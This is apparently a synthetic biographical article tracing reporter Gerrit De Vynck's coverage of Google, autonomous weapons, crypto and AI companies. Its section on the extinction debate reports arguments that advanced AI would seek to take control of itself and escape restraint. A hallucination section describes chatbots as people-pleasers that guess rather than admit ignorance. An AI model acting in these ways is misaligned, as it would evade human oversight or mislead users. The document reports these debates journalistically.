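# Gerrit De Vynck: a career from Bloomberg News to The Washington Post

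## Early career and Bloomberg News, to 2020

Gerrit De Vynck is a technology reporter who covered Canadian companies and then Google for Bloomberg News, the financial news agency, before he joined The Washington Post in San Francisco. At Bloomberg he wrote about Google as a search, advertising and browser company under growing political pressure. He later covered the companies building generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code on request), including Google, for the Post. A speaker biography from HumanX, an AI conference, gives his subject as Big Tech companies "and their influence over society, politics, culture and the economy", which also describes most of what he wrote in 2019.

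In newsrooms, a beat is the subject or set of companies a reporter is assigned to cover. A byline names the people who reported and wrote an article, and a shared byline names several. Syndication is the republication of one news organisation's article by another. Several of De Vynck's Bloomberg stories reached readers that way, some with his name on them and some without.

### From Canadian telecoms to Google

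No reliable public source records where De Vynck studied, whether he worked in student journalism or what jobs he held before Bloomberg. His documented career starts in June 2013, when he joined the agency, according to Roush's *Bloomberg’s De Vynck moves to Google beat; Carville to cover IBM*. He spent three years there covering Canadian telecom, media and technology companies. Roush mentions the big wireless carriers Rogers and Telus, the smartphone pioneer BlackBerry, and startups.

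In September 2017 he switched to covering IBM and the startups and venture capital firms of the US East Coast. He then moved to Google and its parent company, Alphabet, working alongside Mark Bergen, while Olivia Carville took over IBM and the startups. Bloomberg was strengthening its coverage of the largest companies, and Matt Day also joined Spencer Soper to cover Amazon.

Roush's notice is undated. The move must have happened after September 2017, and De Vynck was probably on the new beat by 20 February 2019, when Fortune republished a story about YouTube, which Google owns, under his and Bergen's names. Roush says he stayed in New York, across the country from Google's California headquarters, and the contact line of a March 2019 Bloomberg article also places him in New York.

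### Paying for your own name

On 8 March 2019, Senator Elizabeth Warren, then running for president, proposed breaking up Google, Facebook and Amazon. In *Google's Branded Keyword, Search Dominance Leave Companies at Mercy of the Tech Giant*, published the same day, Barr and De Vynck (2019) addressed the narrower question of why companies pay Google to advertise on searches for their own names.

Google sells advertising space above its search results by letting companies bid on the words people type, including "branded keywords", which are companies' own names. The ride-hailing company Lyft bids on "Lyft" so that its advertisement appears first when someone searches for it. Its rival Uber can bid on the same word, and if Lyft stops paying, Uber can buy the top position and pick up customers who were looking for Lyft. The problem is worse on phones, where people are more likely to click on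 the advertisements at the top of the results than on the free links below. A search for "Lyft" on one of Google's Pixel phones that Friday brought up an advertisement from Lyft, with one from Uber right underneath.

Lyft spent $92.4 million on Google advertising in 2018, more than double what it spent in 2016. Joey Levin, chief executive of IAC, which owned Tinder and Vimeo, told the reporters that nobody could run a business without advertising on Google. IAC was spending about $350 million a quarter on advertising, much of it on Google. Mike Lindell of the bedding company MyPillow said his marketing team had tried going without the "MyPillow" advertisement. Other businesses, including sellers of knock-offs, immediately bought the slot, and MyPillow had to bid more to get it back.

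Google replied that limits on brand-name advertising would restrict competition and make it harder for shoppers to compare products and prices. This argument deserves to be taken seriously, because a customer who types "Lyft" and sees Uber's advertisement learns of an alternative. Lyft's annoyance isn't in itself evidence of harm to anyone else. Levin and Lindell were also large buyers of advertising with an obvious interest in lower prices.

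Bloomberg's *Google Search Dominance Has Businesses Paying for Their Name*, a longer version of the article, offers better evidence in price data from Merkle, an agency that buys Google ads for retailers and other companies. Mark Ballard, Merkle's vice president of research, said the cost of Google search ads of all kinds was rising by about 5 percent a year, when US inflation was 1.6 percent. In the first two quarters of 2018 the cost jumped by 13 and then 12 percent, as growth in clicks slowed. Barr and De Vynck read the pattern, in which prices surge when Google holds back supply and fall when it adds more, as a sign of strong pricing power.

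But Ballard also said that many advertisers were content to pay the higher prices because their returns had risen too, since Google knows so much about its users that ads can be aimed precisely. He made an exception for branded keywords, where "some advertisers will spend beyond what makes sense". Companies that stop buying ads on their own names usually lose traffic, though a well-known company with an unusual name will get some of it back through the free results. Companies might avoid this spending by agreeing not to bid on one another's names, but TravelPass, an online travel agent, was already suing a group of hotel chains that it accused of doing so.

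Fortune's version includes the complaint and Google's denial but omits the price data and Ballard's point that most advertisers were getting their money's worth. It ends with an older dispute, in which the language-teaching company Rosetta Stone sued Google for selling its name as a keyword and Google settled in 2010.

Three weeks after the story ran, the public radio programme Money Talking took up the subject in WNYC's *Google's Advertising Monopoly* (2019), citing Bloomberg for the comparison that Lyft's Google bill came to about 10 percent of its 2018 loss. The comparison is odd, since the size of Lyft's loss depends on much besides Google. The doubling of the bill in two years is more informative.

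### Chrome

In late May, De Vynck (2019) turned from search to Chrome, Google's web browser, in an article under his sole byline. The copy that NDTV carried opens with Samuel Maddock, a developer who had built a browser that let friends watch online video together. He built it on Chromium, the free, open-source version of Chrome, but to play protected video legally he also needed Widevine, a Google tool that authenticates users and prevents piracy. He applied to Google, and four months and ten emails later he received a one-line refusal without a reason. He soon gave up on making a browser.

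De Vynck uses this small case to argue more broadly that a popular free product can become a means of control. Chrome had more than 63 percent of the browser market and about 70 percent on desktop computers, according to the analytics firm StatCounter. Because its share was so large, developers often didn't test their websites in other browsers. Sites then worked worse in those browsers, and frustrated users switched to Chrome. Rival browser makers protected themselves by rebuilding their products on Chromium, as Microsoft was doing that year and Opera had done in 2013. But this made them depend on Google to maintain the code. Most of the programmers who approved changes to Chromium were Google employees, and a small group of senior Google staff settled the major disagreements.

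The people he interviewed described the effects of this dependence. Andreas Gal, a former chief technology officer of Firefox's maker, Mozilla, recalled "dozens and dozens" of occasions when Google updated Gmail or Docs and the service stopped working in Firefox. Google would promise a fix, but it took weeks, and users blamed Firefox in the meantime. Jon von Tetzchner, chief executive of the browser company Vivaldi, complained that Google's services prompted some of his users to download Chrome. He had raised this with Google co-founder Sergey Brin but got no firm commitment that it would stop. In August 2017, Netflix stopped working in Brave, an ad-blocking browser, because Google had changed how Netflix used Widevine without telling Brave. The fix took more than two weeks.

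Most of these sources competed with Google, and De Vynck notes that Gal had since gone to work for Apple, which makes the Safari browser. The Brave episode is the best supported because Brian Bondy, Brave's technology chief, had complained about it on the developer site GitHub at the time. The article does not prove that Google broke rival browsers on purpose. Gal recalled no overt attack on Mozilla, but argued that Google had a financial motive to dominate whether or not it meant to sabotage anyone.

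Darin Fisher, a vice president of engineering on the Chrome team, said Google had no interest in squashing competition because its business needs the web to work for as many people as possible. Google also had a project to make browsers behave more alike. Joe Belfiore of Microsoft, the biggest company moving to Chromium, had no complaints about the collaboration so far. Asked whether that might change, he said they would deal with that if it happened.

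The argument matters beyond the browser makers because of default settings. Earlier that month Google had announced how Chrome would treat cookies, the small files that let advertisers follow people from site to site. Other browsers blocked third-party cookies by default, while Chrome left the choice to the user. De Vynck expected Chrome's approach to become the standard because of its market share. Shares in Criteo, an advertising company that relies on cookies, rose almost 10 percent on the news. On 22 August he wrote another story on the subject, about how Google's privacy plans for Chrome differed from the ideas of Apple and Firefox.

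The Chrome article also shows how easily a reporter's byline can be lost in syndication. NDTV credited De Vynck. TechCentral in South Africa ran the same text as *Rivals bristle over Chrome’s browser dominance* (2019), by "Agency Staff", and the Star Tribune in Minnesota ran it as *Google's Chrome becomes web 'gatekeeper' and rivals complain* (2019), crediting only Bloomberg News. Neither version names him, so a search for his name would miss both.

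### Employees, YouTube and the pandemic

Fortune republished 19 of De Vynck's Bloomberg stories between February 2019 and October 2020, according to the magazine's author listing for him. Sixteen are about Google, Alphabet or YouTube. The articles on market power cover Google from the perspective of its customers and competitors, and many of the others are about its workforce.

On 14 August 2019, De Vynck reported that Google employees were demanding that the company avoid working for US border agencies. By 26 November, Google had fired four employees, he reported with Bergen and Ryan Gallagher. Google said the four had violated data security, while critics called the firings retaliation for protesting. Fortune's headline included both explanations.

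De Vynck also wrote about how Google treated people at different levels of the company. In March 2019 Joel Rosenblatt and De Vynck reported a $150 million stock grant and $90 million in severance for the inventor of Android, Google's phone software, who faced an accusation of sexual misconduct. In June 2020 De Vynck covered Google's promise to hire more Black workers at senior levels.

In February 2019 Bergen, De Vynck and Christopher Palmeri reported that Disney and Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, had pulled their advertisements from YouTube after a blogger claimed that a "pedophilia ring" was operating there. On 28 August, De Vynck reported that YouTube would launch a site for children, after long criticism for showing them inappropriate videos. The February story complicates the branded-keyword article's picture of businesses with no choice but to pay Google, because Disney could leave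 YouTube, at least for a while, without the risk Lyft had reason to fear, that Uber would take its place in the search results.

From the end of February 2020, De Vynck mostly covered the pandemic, beginning with Google's cancellation of a large conference in Las Vegas. In mid-March he reported on a coronavirus testing website that Google was developing for the United States.

The 3 April story, which he wrote with Kristen V. Brown, is the closest to his earlier work. In it, they reported that Google would use its maps data to publish "mobility reports" summarizing people's movements during the pandemic. More than a billion people use Google Maps, and the company can see their movements in real time. Google's ability to track people was a privacy and advertising concern in the Chrome article, but now the company was offering the public a product of that ability as help in an emergency. In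 May, Mark Gurman and De Vynck reported that an Apple and Google tool for contact tracing, or finding people whom an infected person may have exposed, had come a big step closer to use. In late July, De Vynck reported that Google would let its employees work from home until July 2021.

### Working with colleagues

De Vynck shared the byline on nine of the 19 stories in Fortune's listing, with nine other Bloomberg reporters in total. Only Bergen, his colleague on the Google beat, appears more than once, on the stories about the YouTube advertisers, the four dismissals and the cancelled conference. Some of the shared stories were outside that beat, including one with Ben Brody about the tricks technology companies use to get people's data and one with Ellen Huet about the new chief executive of WeWork, the office-rental company.

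The four earliest stories, from February to early April 2019, are all co-written, while ten of the next fifteen are his alone. He may have been settling into a new beat, but the sample is too small to establish that. It includes only Bloomberg stories that Fortune selected, with none from his years in Canada or his time covering IBM, and it omits the Chrome article, his most substantial solo piece of 2019.

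The last story in the listing, from 29 October 2020, reports a 6 percent jump in Alphabet's shares as advertising sales recovered. In December, The Washington Post announced that it had hired De Vynck to cover Alphabet from San Francisco.

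## Joining The Washington Post, 2020 to 2022

The Washington Post announced De Vynck's hiring on its public relations page. A copy archived on 18 December 2020 lists the notice as a day old. He would be the paper's "AI and algorithms reporter" in San Francisco, covering Google, Alphabet and "the power of algorithms". He moved there from New York and was now a short drive from Google's headquarters.

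### The AI and algorithms beat

De Vynck had AI in his job title almost two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but the Post already had an AI beat when it hired him. Its editors had assigned Drew Harwell to cover AI and big data in December 2017, according to *Washington Post taps Harwell to cover AI and big data* (Roush, 2017). They asked him to look into the hidden biases of algorithms and companies' collection of faces and voices, and did not limit the beat to any one company.

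In October 2018, the Post added 11 technology jobs to the 14 it already had. Talking Biz News, a trade site about business journalism, listed an "artificial intelligence and algorithm reporter" among the new jobs. David Cho, the Post's business editor, told Griffith (2019), in *Washington Post expands tech reporting*, that technology companies had "enormous influence over people's lives". In a passage of the interview that Talking Biz News reprinted, Cho said one reporter would cover consumer electronics along with Apple and Samsung, and another would cover "artificial intelligence, and Google and Microsoft and Amazon".

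The AI job went to Greg Bensinger of The Wall Street Journal, who had also spent six years at Bloomberg News. In a memo published in *Washington Post hires WSJ reporter Bensinger* (Roush, 2019), the editors listed Google first among the companies whose use of AI and algorithms he would cover. Bensinger started on 25 March 2019 and stayed for less than a year. *Washington Post tech reporter Bensinger to join NY Times opinion page* (Roush, 2020) reports that The New York Times hired him in February 2020 to write about technology for its opinion section. The Times highlighted three of his Post stories, about Uber's internal investigators, games in Amazon's warehouses and people who try to live without Google. Only the last is about Google, so Bensinger evidently had room to cover other companies.

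An undated advertisement on Talking Biz News was probably for the job De Vynck took, since its 13 March deadline fits 2020. The Post wanted someone to cover Alphabet's many divisions, its leaders and its "enormous workforce", and then to examine how other Silicon Valley companies used AI. The job would focus on competition, data collection, privacy and disinformation. De Vynck had written about nearly all of this at Bloomberg, including Chrome's market power and the employees Google fired. If the advertisement is from 2020, the Post announced his hire nine months after the deadline.

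In practice, much of the job was reporting on Big Tech. The SXSW festival in Austin published a biography of De Vynck for an event in March 2023. It describes his subject in the same terms as his HumanX biography and doesn't mention AI. SXSW takes its programme descriptions from participants, so he or his hosts may well have chosen this description.

The technology desk grew soon after he arrived. In February 2021 the Post announced eight more positions, which would bring the team to 27 reporters, editors and video journalists, according to TVNewsCheck's *Washington Post Adding Eight News Tech News Positions*. Cho said the need was clear because lawmakers were trying to regulate a fast-growing industry. The Post also said readership of its technology coverage had grown 40 percent in 2020. Most of the new jobs were in technology policy and personal technology, others were in data, news analysis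 and technology at work, and none was for AI.

In February, MediaPost's *'Washington Post' Ups Tech Coverage, Hires More Reporters* (2021) put the enlarged team at 27 and the increase at more than 40 percent, which fits growth from 19. MediaPost's later *'Washington Post' Hires Will Oremus As A Technology Writer* puts the team at 35, which probably counts the eight new positions twice. A team of 19 would have been six short of the 25 the Post planned in 2018, so either some of those jobs were empty by then or the paper had changed how it counted.

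### Autonomous weapons

In July 2021, De Vynck wrote *The U.S. says humans will always be in control of AI weapons* (De Vynck, 2021), an article about weapons that can find and attack a target without a human decision. The Nation Thailand ran the full text a day later without his name, but a website of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, credits him.

Thirty countries supported the total ban on AI weapons that human rights activists had long demanded. The US military said the concerns were overblown and that humans could control such weapons effectively. Russia's government said nobody could ban true AI weapons because they didn't exist yet.

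The fullest American case against a ban came from a panel whose members included Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, Andy Jassy of Amazon and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. In a 756-page report for Congress, published that March, they argued that a ban would be hard to enforce and might stop the United States from using weapons it already had. They doubted that anyone could define the banned weapons clearly without also constraining existing American forces. Their argument is hard to reconcile with the Russian position, because a ban could threaten existing American weapons only if some of them were already something like autonomous weapons. Russia could reply that those aren't "true" AI weapons, and the dispute would then be about the definition.

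De Vynck tried to settle the matter by showing what armies were already using. He opened with Libya, where in spring 2020 small drones dived onto Khalifa Hifter's retreating soldiers and exploded. A UN group of experts reported that drones able to operate without human control had "hunted down" the soldiers. Turkey used the same model of quadcopter to patrol its border with Syria. In September 2020, Azerbaijan attacked Armenian-held territory with Turkish and Israeli "loitering munitions", drones that circle an area and crash into an enemy radar. Samsung's arms division had built sentry guns by 2010 that could recognize a person and fire, and Israel had put similar guns on its border with Gaza.

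De Vynck concluded from these cases that "weapons that make their own decisions are already killing people". His evidence shows something slightly weaker, that armies had deployed weapons capable of killing without a human decision. That is enough to answer the Russian claim on any ordinary reading of it. The loitering munitions also had a remote-control mode, and he conceded that outsiders couldn't know whether a human had made the final decision on any target. South Korea and Israel both said that people controlled the sentry guns. The Libyan case comes closest to supporting his conclusion, since he describes drones choosing their own targets there, but the finding he attributes to the UN group is about what the drones were able to do.

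His oldest case is also the most troubling for the American position. In March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, the computer of a US Patriot missile battery wrongly identified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile diving towards the battery. The system flashed warnings to its crew, who fired and killed the two men in the jet, Kevin Main and Dave Williams. Their squadron commander, Derek Watson, was flying just ahead and had swerved and released flares because he thought the missile was heading for him. Almost two weeks later a Patriot killed a US Navy pilot, Nathan Dennis White. Strict new rules effectively took the batteries out of the war only after his death.

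Humans decided to fire on the Tornado, but their involvement didn't save its crew. Daan Kayser of PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, told De Vynck that people tend to trust a computer's advice, and asked how much the human was still involved. The Pentagon's 2012 guidelines required that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons. A Patriot crew with seconds to act might meet that requirement while only approving the computer's error.

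Paul Scharre, a former Special Operations soldier who had helped draft the guidelines, was the most balanced of the experts. He said autonomy increases gradually through upgrades. A missile that once homed in on a single enemy might get software to track several and choose the one it is most likely to hit, making it hard to say when human control ended. But he also said technology was making remote control easier, so an operator who realized a missile might hit civilians could call it off in flight.

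Kayser thought the demand for speed would win out. The US and British militaries were developing swarms of small drones, and he asked how anyone could control 90 of them if they made their own decisions. He compared the danger to "flash crashes" on the stock market, in which trading programs react to one another faster than people can follow.

De Vynck thought a binding global treaty was unlikely, and the pandemic had just postponed a meeting in Geneva. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who had long led the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, argued that a ban could work even if some countries didn't sign it. The United States had refused to join the 2010 ban on cluster munitions, but American companies stopped making them because of the controversy. That is a reasonable precedent, though they are much easier to recognize than a change in a missile's software.

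Kayser, Wareham and a third expert, Peter Asaro, all worked for or had helped to found groups seeking limits on these weapons. No named serving American officer defends US policy in the article. The article mentions Google only as Schmidt's former employer and in a list of companies spending billions on AI.

### Exposure apps and cryptocurrency

In May 2020, while at Bloomberg, De Vynck reported that Apple and Google's contact-tracing tool was close to release. He covered it again on 29 December 2021 with Cat Zakrzewski, whom the Post had chosen to run its newsletter on Washington and Silicon Valley. The tool, by then called "exposure notification", warned people whose phones had been near the phone of someone who later tested positive for the coronavirus.

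The exposure notification system depended on infected people reporting their results, and few did. Pixel Envy's *A Year and a Half After the Joint Exposure Notification Framework Was Launched* quotes the article's main figures. More than 20 states, including Florida and Texas, didn't use the system. Californians had activated it on more than 15 million devices, but fewer than 120,000 of the state's nearly 3.9 million cases since its launch, about 3 percent, were reported through it. A co-chair of a pandemic technology task force told the reporters that the apps were "not really talked about as part of the mitigation strategy" (quoted in Tsai, 2022, *Exposure Notification Update, January 2022*).

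Karen L. Howard of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, partly blamed weak American privacy law. Nick Heer, who writes Pixel Envy, looked at countries with stricter laws and found that in Ireland only a quarter of cases had been entered in the app. Heer was unimpressed, but that is about eight times California's share, which gives Howard's explanation some support. A commenter on Tsai's post cited a peer-reviewed estimate that the app in England and Wales, built on the same system, had prevented at least 4,200 deaths in its first three months. If that estimate is roughly right, low use contributed more to the American failure than the technology did.

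De Vynck's reporting moved further from Google when he covered cryptocurrency. His March 2022 article, *Islam has a rich tradition around finance. Crypto is prompting new questions* (De Vynck, 2022), was about whether Muslims may own it. The South African site Tonight credited the text only to the Post, while the audio service Curio named De Vynck as the author.

The Koran forbids earning interest on loans, so Mu'aawiyah Tucker, a London programmer who had studied Islamic law in Medina, had tried for years to avoid ordinary banks. He put savings into gold and then discovered bitcoin, which he came to see as a way out of a bad financial system. But in November 2021, the head of religious decrees at Indonesia's council of Islamic scholars announced a ruling against trading cryptocurrencies, which he likened to a bet. Price swings gave some support to that comparison. The total value of cryptocurrencies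 had risen from $770 billion to $2.9 trillion that year, and a crash in January 2022 wiped out nearly half of it.

Anas Amatayakul, who had advised the Islamic Bank of Thailand, objected more carefully. Islamic finance traditionally required physical backing such as gold, but scholars came to accept currencies like the dollar because a recognizable authority issues and guarantees them. He asked of cryptocurrency, "Who issues it?" and advised Muslims to stay away for now.

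Tucker thought the resistance came mostly from scholars who didn't understand the technology, and he recalled spending seven hours explaining it to one of them. Muneer Khan, a Dubai lawyer who specializes in Islamic finance, agreed that few scholars understood modern finance. But a better understanding wouldn't resolve Amatayakul's objection. Amatayakul wants a central authority behind the transactions, and cryptocurrency lets Tucker do without a bank because it has no such authority.

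### Dan O'Dowd and Tesla

On 13 November 2022 the Post published "The tech CEO spending millions to stop Elon Musk", a profile of Dan O'Dowd. Its attribution to De Vynck is less certain than for the other three stories, because The E-Sylum's *Dan O'Dowd Takes On Tesla* (2022) reprints long extracts without a byline. The E-Sylum is a newsletter for coin collectors, who knew O'Dowd as the owner of the world's most expensive coin collection.

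O'Dowd wanted Tesla's Full Self-Driving software off the roads before Musk could release it worldwide. The software let a car drive itself on highways and city streets. O'Dowd had bought a Tesla to test it, and filmed the car appearing to cross the centre line towards oncoming traffic, miss stop signs and fail to slow down in a school zone. In his best-known video, the car ran down child-sized mannequins.

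The profile traces the campaign to his career. The year after he left the California Institute of Technology, he designed a debugger, a program that finds faults in other programs. In 1982 he founded Green Hills Software, whose first big sale was to the maker of the B-1B bomber. He came to believe that bad software was spreading into cars, power plants and other things people's lives depend on. His expertise is a reason to listen to him, but he also had a commercial interest, as Fortune (2022) described him that August as a supplier to the car industry.

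By then, Tesla's lawyers had ordered him to take down the mannequin video. He refused, and mocked Musk for threatening a critic while calling himself a defender of free speech. He said that Twitter, which Musk had just bought, rejected one of his advertisements the week of the profile.

Regulators had so far given makers of self-driving technology room to experiment. Three months later, Tesla agreed to a recall under pressure from safety regulators, who had found that the software increased the risk of a collision. Hetzner (2023) reported that O'Dowd, who had just spent $600,000 on a Super Bowl advertisement against the software, declared a partial victory. The recall supports his general warning about the software, but it doesn't show whether his mannequin test was fair.

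## Covering AI companies and AI risk, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In his first two years at the Post, De Vynck had covered subjects ranging from drones to Islamic finance, but most of his documented stories from January 2023 onwards are about the companies building chatbots and the systems they built. At Bloomberg he had described Google as too strong for its customers and rivals, but he and his Post colleagues were now writing about its fear that a start-up might overtake it.

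### Google and Meta speed up

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (27 January 2023) reprints an article De Vynck wrote for the Post with Nitasha Tiku and Will Oremus. They interviewed six current and former Google and Meta employees. ChatGPT had attracted more than a million users in five days, and the employees described growing pressure to release AI products faster, possibly at the expense of safety. Meta staff were circulating memos that urged quicker approvals. The three reporters also cited a New York Times report that Google had declared a "code red" and proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of potential harm.

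Both companies had reasons to be careful. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in less than a day, after trolls got it to call for a race war. In November 2022 Meta took down Galactica, a tool that summarized scientific research, after three days of complaints about errors and bias.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, thought his company had been too careful with Blenderbot, a similar chatbot it had released to little public interest three months before ChatGPT. "The reason it was boring was because it was made safe," LeCun said, citing how it changed the subject when users asked about religion. ChatGPT, by contrast, would compare God to a flyswatter. LeCun's explanation is only partly convincing, because Blenderbot had also made racist comments, and Meta defended it and left it online.

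Google also worried about its search business. Employees had been sending memos for years about adding chat to search, but a chatbot that gives one answer leaves less space for ads than a page of links. De Vynck's 2019 story about Lyft and Uber bidding for the space above the results shows how much that space was worth. Google could also be liable if a single answer was harmful or plagiarized. One former Google AI researcher said the company didn't want the responsibility of giving single answers.

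Timnit Gebru, who had helped lead Google's Ethical AI team until the company fired her, thought Google's caution had more to do with money than ethics. In her view, Google had lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation, but ChatGPT might have changed that by threatening its core business. She also doubted that ethics staff were about to lose power, because she thought they had never had any: "If we were lucky, we'd get invited to a meeting." Rumman Chowdhury, who had led an ethics team at Twitter until Elon Musk disbanded it in November, expected companies to sideline such critics further.

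Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and left to start a rival company, gave the Post much the same explanation in May. He said Google and its peers had held back because they "weren't willing to undermine their existing revenue streams and business models", not out of caution. Gebru and Suleyman had different reasons to think badly of Google, but the code red fits their account better than it fits Google's assurance that it was still testing its technology for safety.

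By waiting, Google had missed out on user feedback as well as publicity. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, said OpenAI had an advantage because people had been using its models for two years and telling it which answers were bad. He said its technology wasn't necessarily better than Google's or Meta's. OpenAI used these ratings in "reinforcement learning from human feedback", a method that trains a model towards the answers people prefer. Noam Shazeer, a former Google researcher who helped invent the transformer, the design underlying the new chatbots, said engagement at his start-up, Character.AI, rose by more than 30 percent the first time he applied user feedback.

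That gave some support to OpenAI's policy of releasing products early, often as test versions, and fixing problems as they appeared. But a rise in engagement shows that users liked the product more, and is weak evidence about whether it was safer. The ethicists had objected that billions of people might encounter the problems before anyone had studied them.

For years Google had published its research freely but held back many of the products that research made possible. In February 2023 Jeff Dean, its longtime head of AI, told his staff to hold off sharing their work with outsiders until the company had turned it into products. The Post's story about this change had appeared by 4 May, when Slashdot posted an extract, *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. Neither the extract nor a full copy, *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, names the reporters, who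 were probably Tiku and De Vynck.

Dean had run his department like a university, and it had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. He told the staff that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading those studies. There was much truth in this, since the transformer, the T in ChatGPT, came from a Google paper. Employees watching the meeting online responded with cheerful emoji, and one told the Post that "OpenAI was beating us at our own game".

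Others saw a risk that rivals would publish the same discoveries first and that Google would use the extra approvals to bury inconvenient papers. Some researchers had joined on the understanding that they could publish, and a number of them left. The restrictions also made it harder for outsiders to check Google's models just as the company was releasing them faster. Google gave its staff about 20 policy priorities for its chatbot, Bard, and one employee called them "reasonably clear and relatively robust". Others thought the scoring of new products was for show and wanted Google to disclose its training data or let outside experts examine the models.

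Google also merged its two AI laboratories, DeepMind and Dean's Google Brain, under DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. At a conference in early May, the same week as the Post's story, Hassabis said human-level AI might be "just a few years, maybe … a decade away". Google's leaders had previously avoided such talk.

### The extinction debate

On 20 May 2023, De Vynck published *The debate over whether AI will destroy us is dividing Silicon Valley* under his sole byline. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just told Congress that AI could "cause significant harm to the world" and called for regulation. De Vynck wrote that "formerly fringe" beliefs about machines turning on people were gaining ground. Many researchers and engineers thought these beliefs had no basis in good science and distracted from harm that AI was already doing.

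His best-known source among those worried about AI was Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had recently left Google to speak more freely. Hinton had once expected AI to surpass human intelligence in 30 to 100 years and now thought it could take five to 20. "It's as if aliens have landed or are just about to land," he said, adding that people failed to notice because the aliens spoke good English. He had changed his mind after asking the latest models complicated questions that he thought they had to understand in order to answer.

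Anthony Aguirre argued that AI would be dangerous because systems able to reason better than people would try to take control of themselves, and restraining them would become more and more complicated. Meanwhile, companies were racing to build them with little oversight. Aguirre ran the Future of Life Institute, which had campaigned against autonomous weapons before De Vynck covered them in 2021. In March, he had helped organize a letter asking for a six-month pause in training new models. Its 27,000 signatories included Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of computer science's highest award.

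As a counterpoint, De Vynck quoted Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI start-up Cohere and said that far more active researchers were working on current risks than on existential ones. Engineers inside the largest companies told him, anonymously, that an AI takeover was nothing to worry about at present. This is useful evidence of industry opinion, but he did not say how many engineers told him this, and what most researchers work on is a poor guide to what could eventually happen. Hooker's better argument was that the danger from a technology usually increases gradually and that "most risk compounds from limitations that are currently present". If that is right, work on today's failures is also the best preparation for worse ones.

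The harshest critics were Gebru, Margaret Mitchell, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major. In a paper they wrote in 2020, they had called large language models, the systems behind chatbots, "stochastic parrots", meaning that the models string words together according to probability without understanding them. They answered the pause letter with their own, in which they dismissed "a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse" and asked people to look instead at the companies, which they accused of exploitation and concentrating power.

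The two sides disagreed about the factual question of whether the models understand anything, and about what deserves attention. If the parrot argument is right about the first question, Aguirre's superior reasoner is a long way off. But as Hinton argued, knowing that a model learned by predicting words doesn't settle what it had to learn to predict them well.

Microsoft researchers had made a similar case in March, reporting "sparks" of general intelligence in OpenAI's GPT-4. Although the model had learned from text, it could draw a unicorn and explain how to stack eggs and other objects without breaking the eggs. De Vynck also noted that sceptics had replied that Microsoft, which had spent billions on its partnership with OpenAI, would gain if people thought the technology was more advanced than it was.

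The complaint about distraction is a weaker answer to Hinton, because a danger can be both distracting and real. Aguirre told De Vynck that people should worry about extinction along with present-day problems. The complaint is stronger against executives, who may find a distant catastrophe more comfortable to discuss than copyright or privacy. De Vynck's coverage of Musk partly supports this criticism. Musk was the most famous person to sign the call for a pause, and he was buying the expensive computers needed to train his own models.

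De Vynck didn't choose a side. He wrote in his own voice that bias, false information, surveillance and weapons that kill without human control were current problems. He called the existential risks starker but said many people would find them less concrete and harder to quantify. He noted that Google had fired Blake Lemoine, an engineer who believed one of its models was sentient, and that Lemoine's views no longer seemed so out of place. The article ends with the Microsoft team admitting that every attempt to define intelligence has problems.

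De Vynck slightly oversimplifies the split between worried outsiders and calm company engineers. Altman ran OpenAI, the company that had started the race, and Hassabis, who thought human-level AI might be only years away, was now in charge of Google's AI work. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described both views of the models on television in April and asked for humility.

### False answers

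Ten days later, in *ChatGPT 'hallucinates.' Some researchers worry it isn't fixable*, De Vynck (2023) covered a fault that both camps could observe. The industry uses "hallucination" to describe a chatbot's tendency to make things up and present them as fact. He reported that most researchers thought this came from the design itself. A language model predicts the most fitting thing to say next, based on the text it has processed, and has no separate way to check whether the result is true.

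Yilun Du, an MIT researcher who had been a research fellow at OpenAI, said nobody trains the models to admit ignorance. They became what De Vynck called "precocious people-pleasers", guessing when they should say they don't know. Du's explanation is more hopeful than the headline, since companies could presumably change the training. Even if the errors are inherent in the design, they could become much rarer, and Du had co-written a paper on one way to reduce them.

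This doesn't refute Hinton either, since a model might understand a difficult question and still have no way to check its answer. The more immediate problem was that companies were putting the models into search engines, medicine and law. The Post's story of 4 May had already quoted Percy Liang of Stanford, whose study of AI search tools found that only about 70 percent of their citations were correct. Google's staff had hesitated to replace a list of links with a single answer because they feared such errors.

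Later in 2023 De Vynck interviewed James Manyika, a senior Google executive. In the copy published by The Herald of Zimbabwe, Manyika calls AI "an amazing, powerful, transformational technology" and concedes that "bad things could happen". De Vynck, firmer here than in the extinction article, replied with examples of harm that had already happened. ChatGPT had falsely accused a real law professor in a sexual harassment scandal it invented. People had used open versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion to make realistic pictures of child sexual abuse. Several chatbots, including Bard, had recommended dangerously low-calorie diets.

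By autumn 2024, AI accounted for most of his work. The media database Prowly lists ten of his stories from those months, and eight are about AI. The other two are about a federal investigation into Microsoft's cloud business and the search for survivors of Hurricane Helene. Several of the AI stories are about government. They cover California governor Gavin Newsom's veto of a bill that would have made companies test their most powerful systems before releasing them, a White House order for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to use more AI, and moves by Meta and Anthropic to make it easier for those agencies to use their AI.

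### Google and the Israeli military

On 21 January 2025, the Post published *Google rushed to sell AI tools to Israel’s military after Hamas attack*, an investigation that relied on internal Google documents. The reposted text is missing the main byline and names only Elizabeth Dwoskin and Alisa Shodiyev Kaff, as contributors. The subject was part of De Vynck's beat.

Google and Amazon had shared a multibillion-dollar contract called Nimbus since 2021, under which they built data centres in Israel and supplied its government with computing and storage. Employees at both companies protested, and in 2024 Google fired more than 50 people over the protests, compared with the four whose dismissals De Vynck had reported in 2019. Google maintained that Nimbus was not meant for secret or especially sensitive work, or for military work involving weapons or intelligence.

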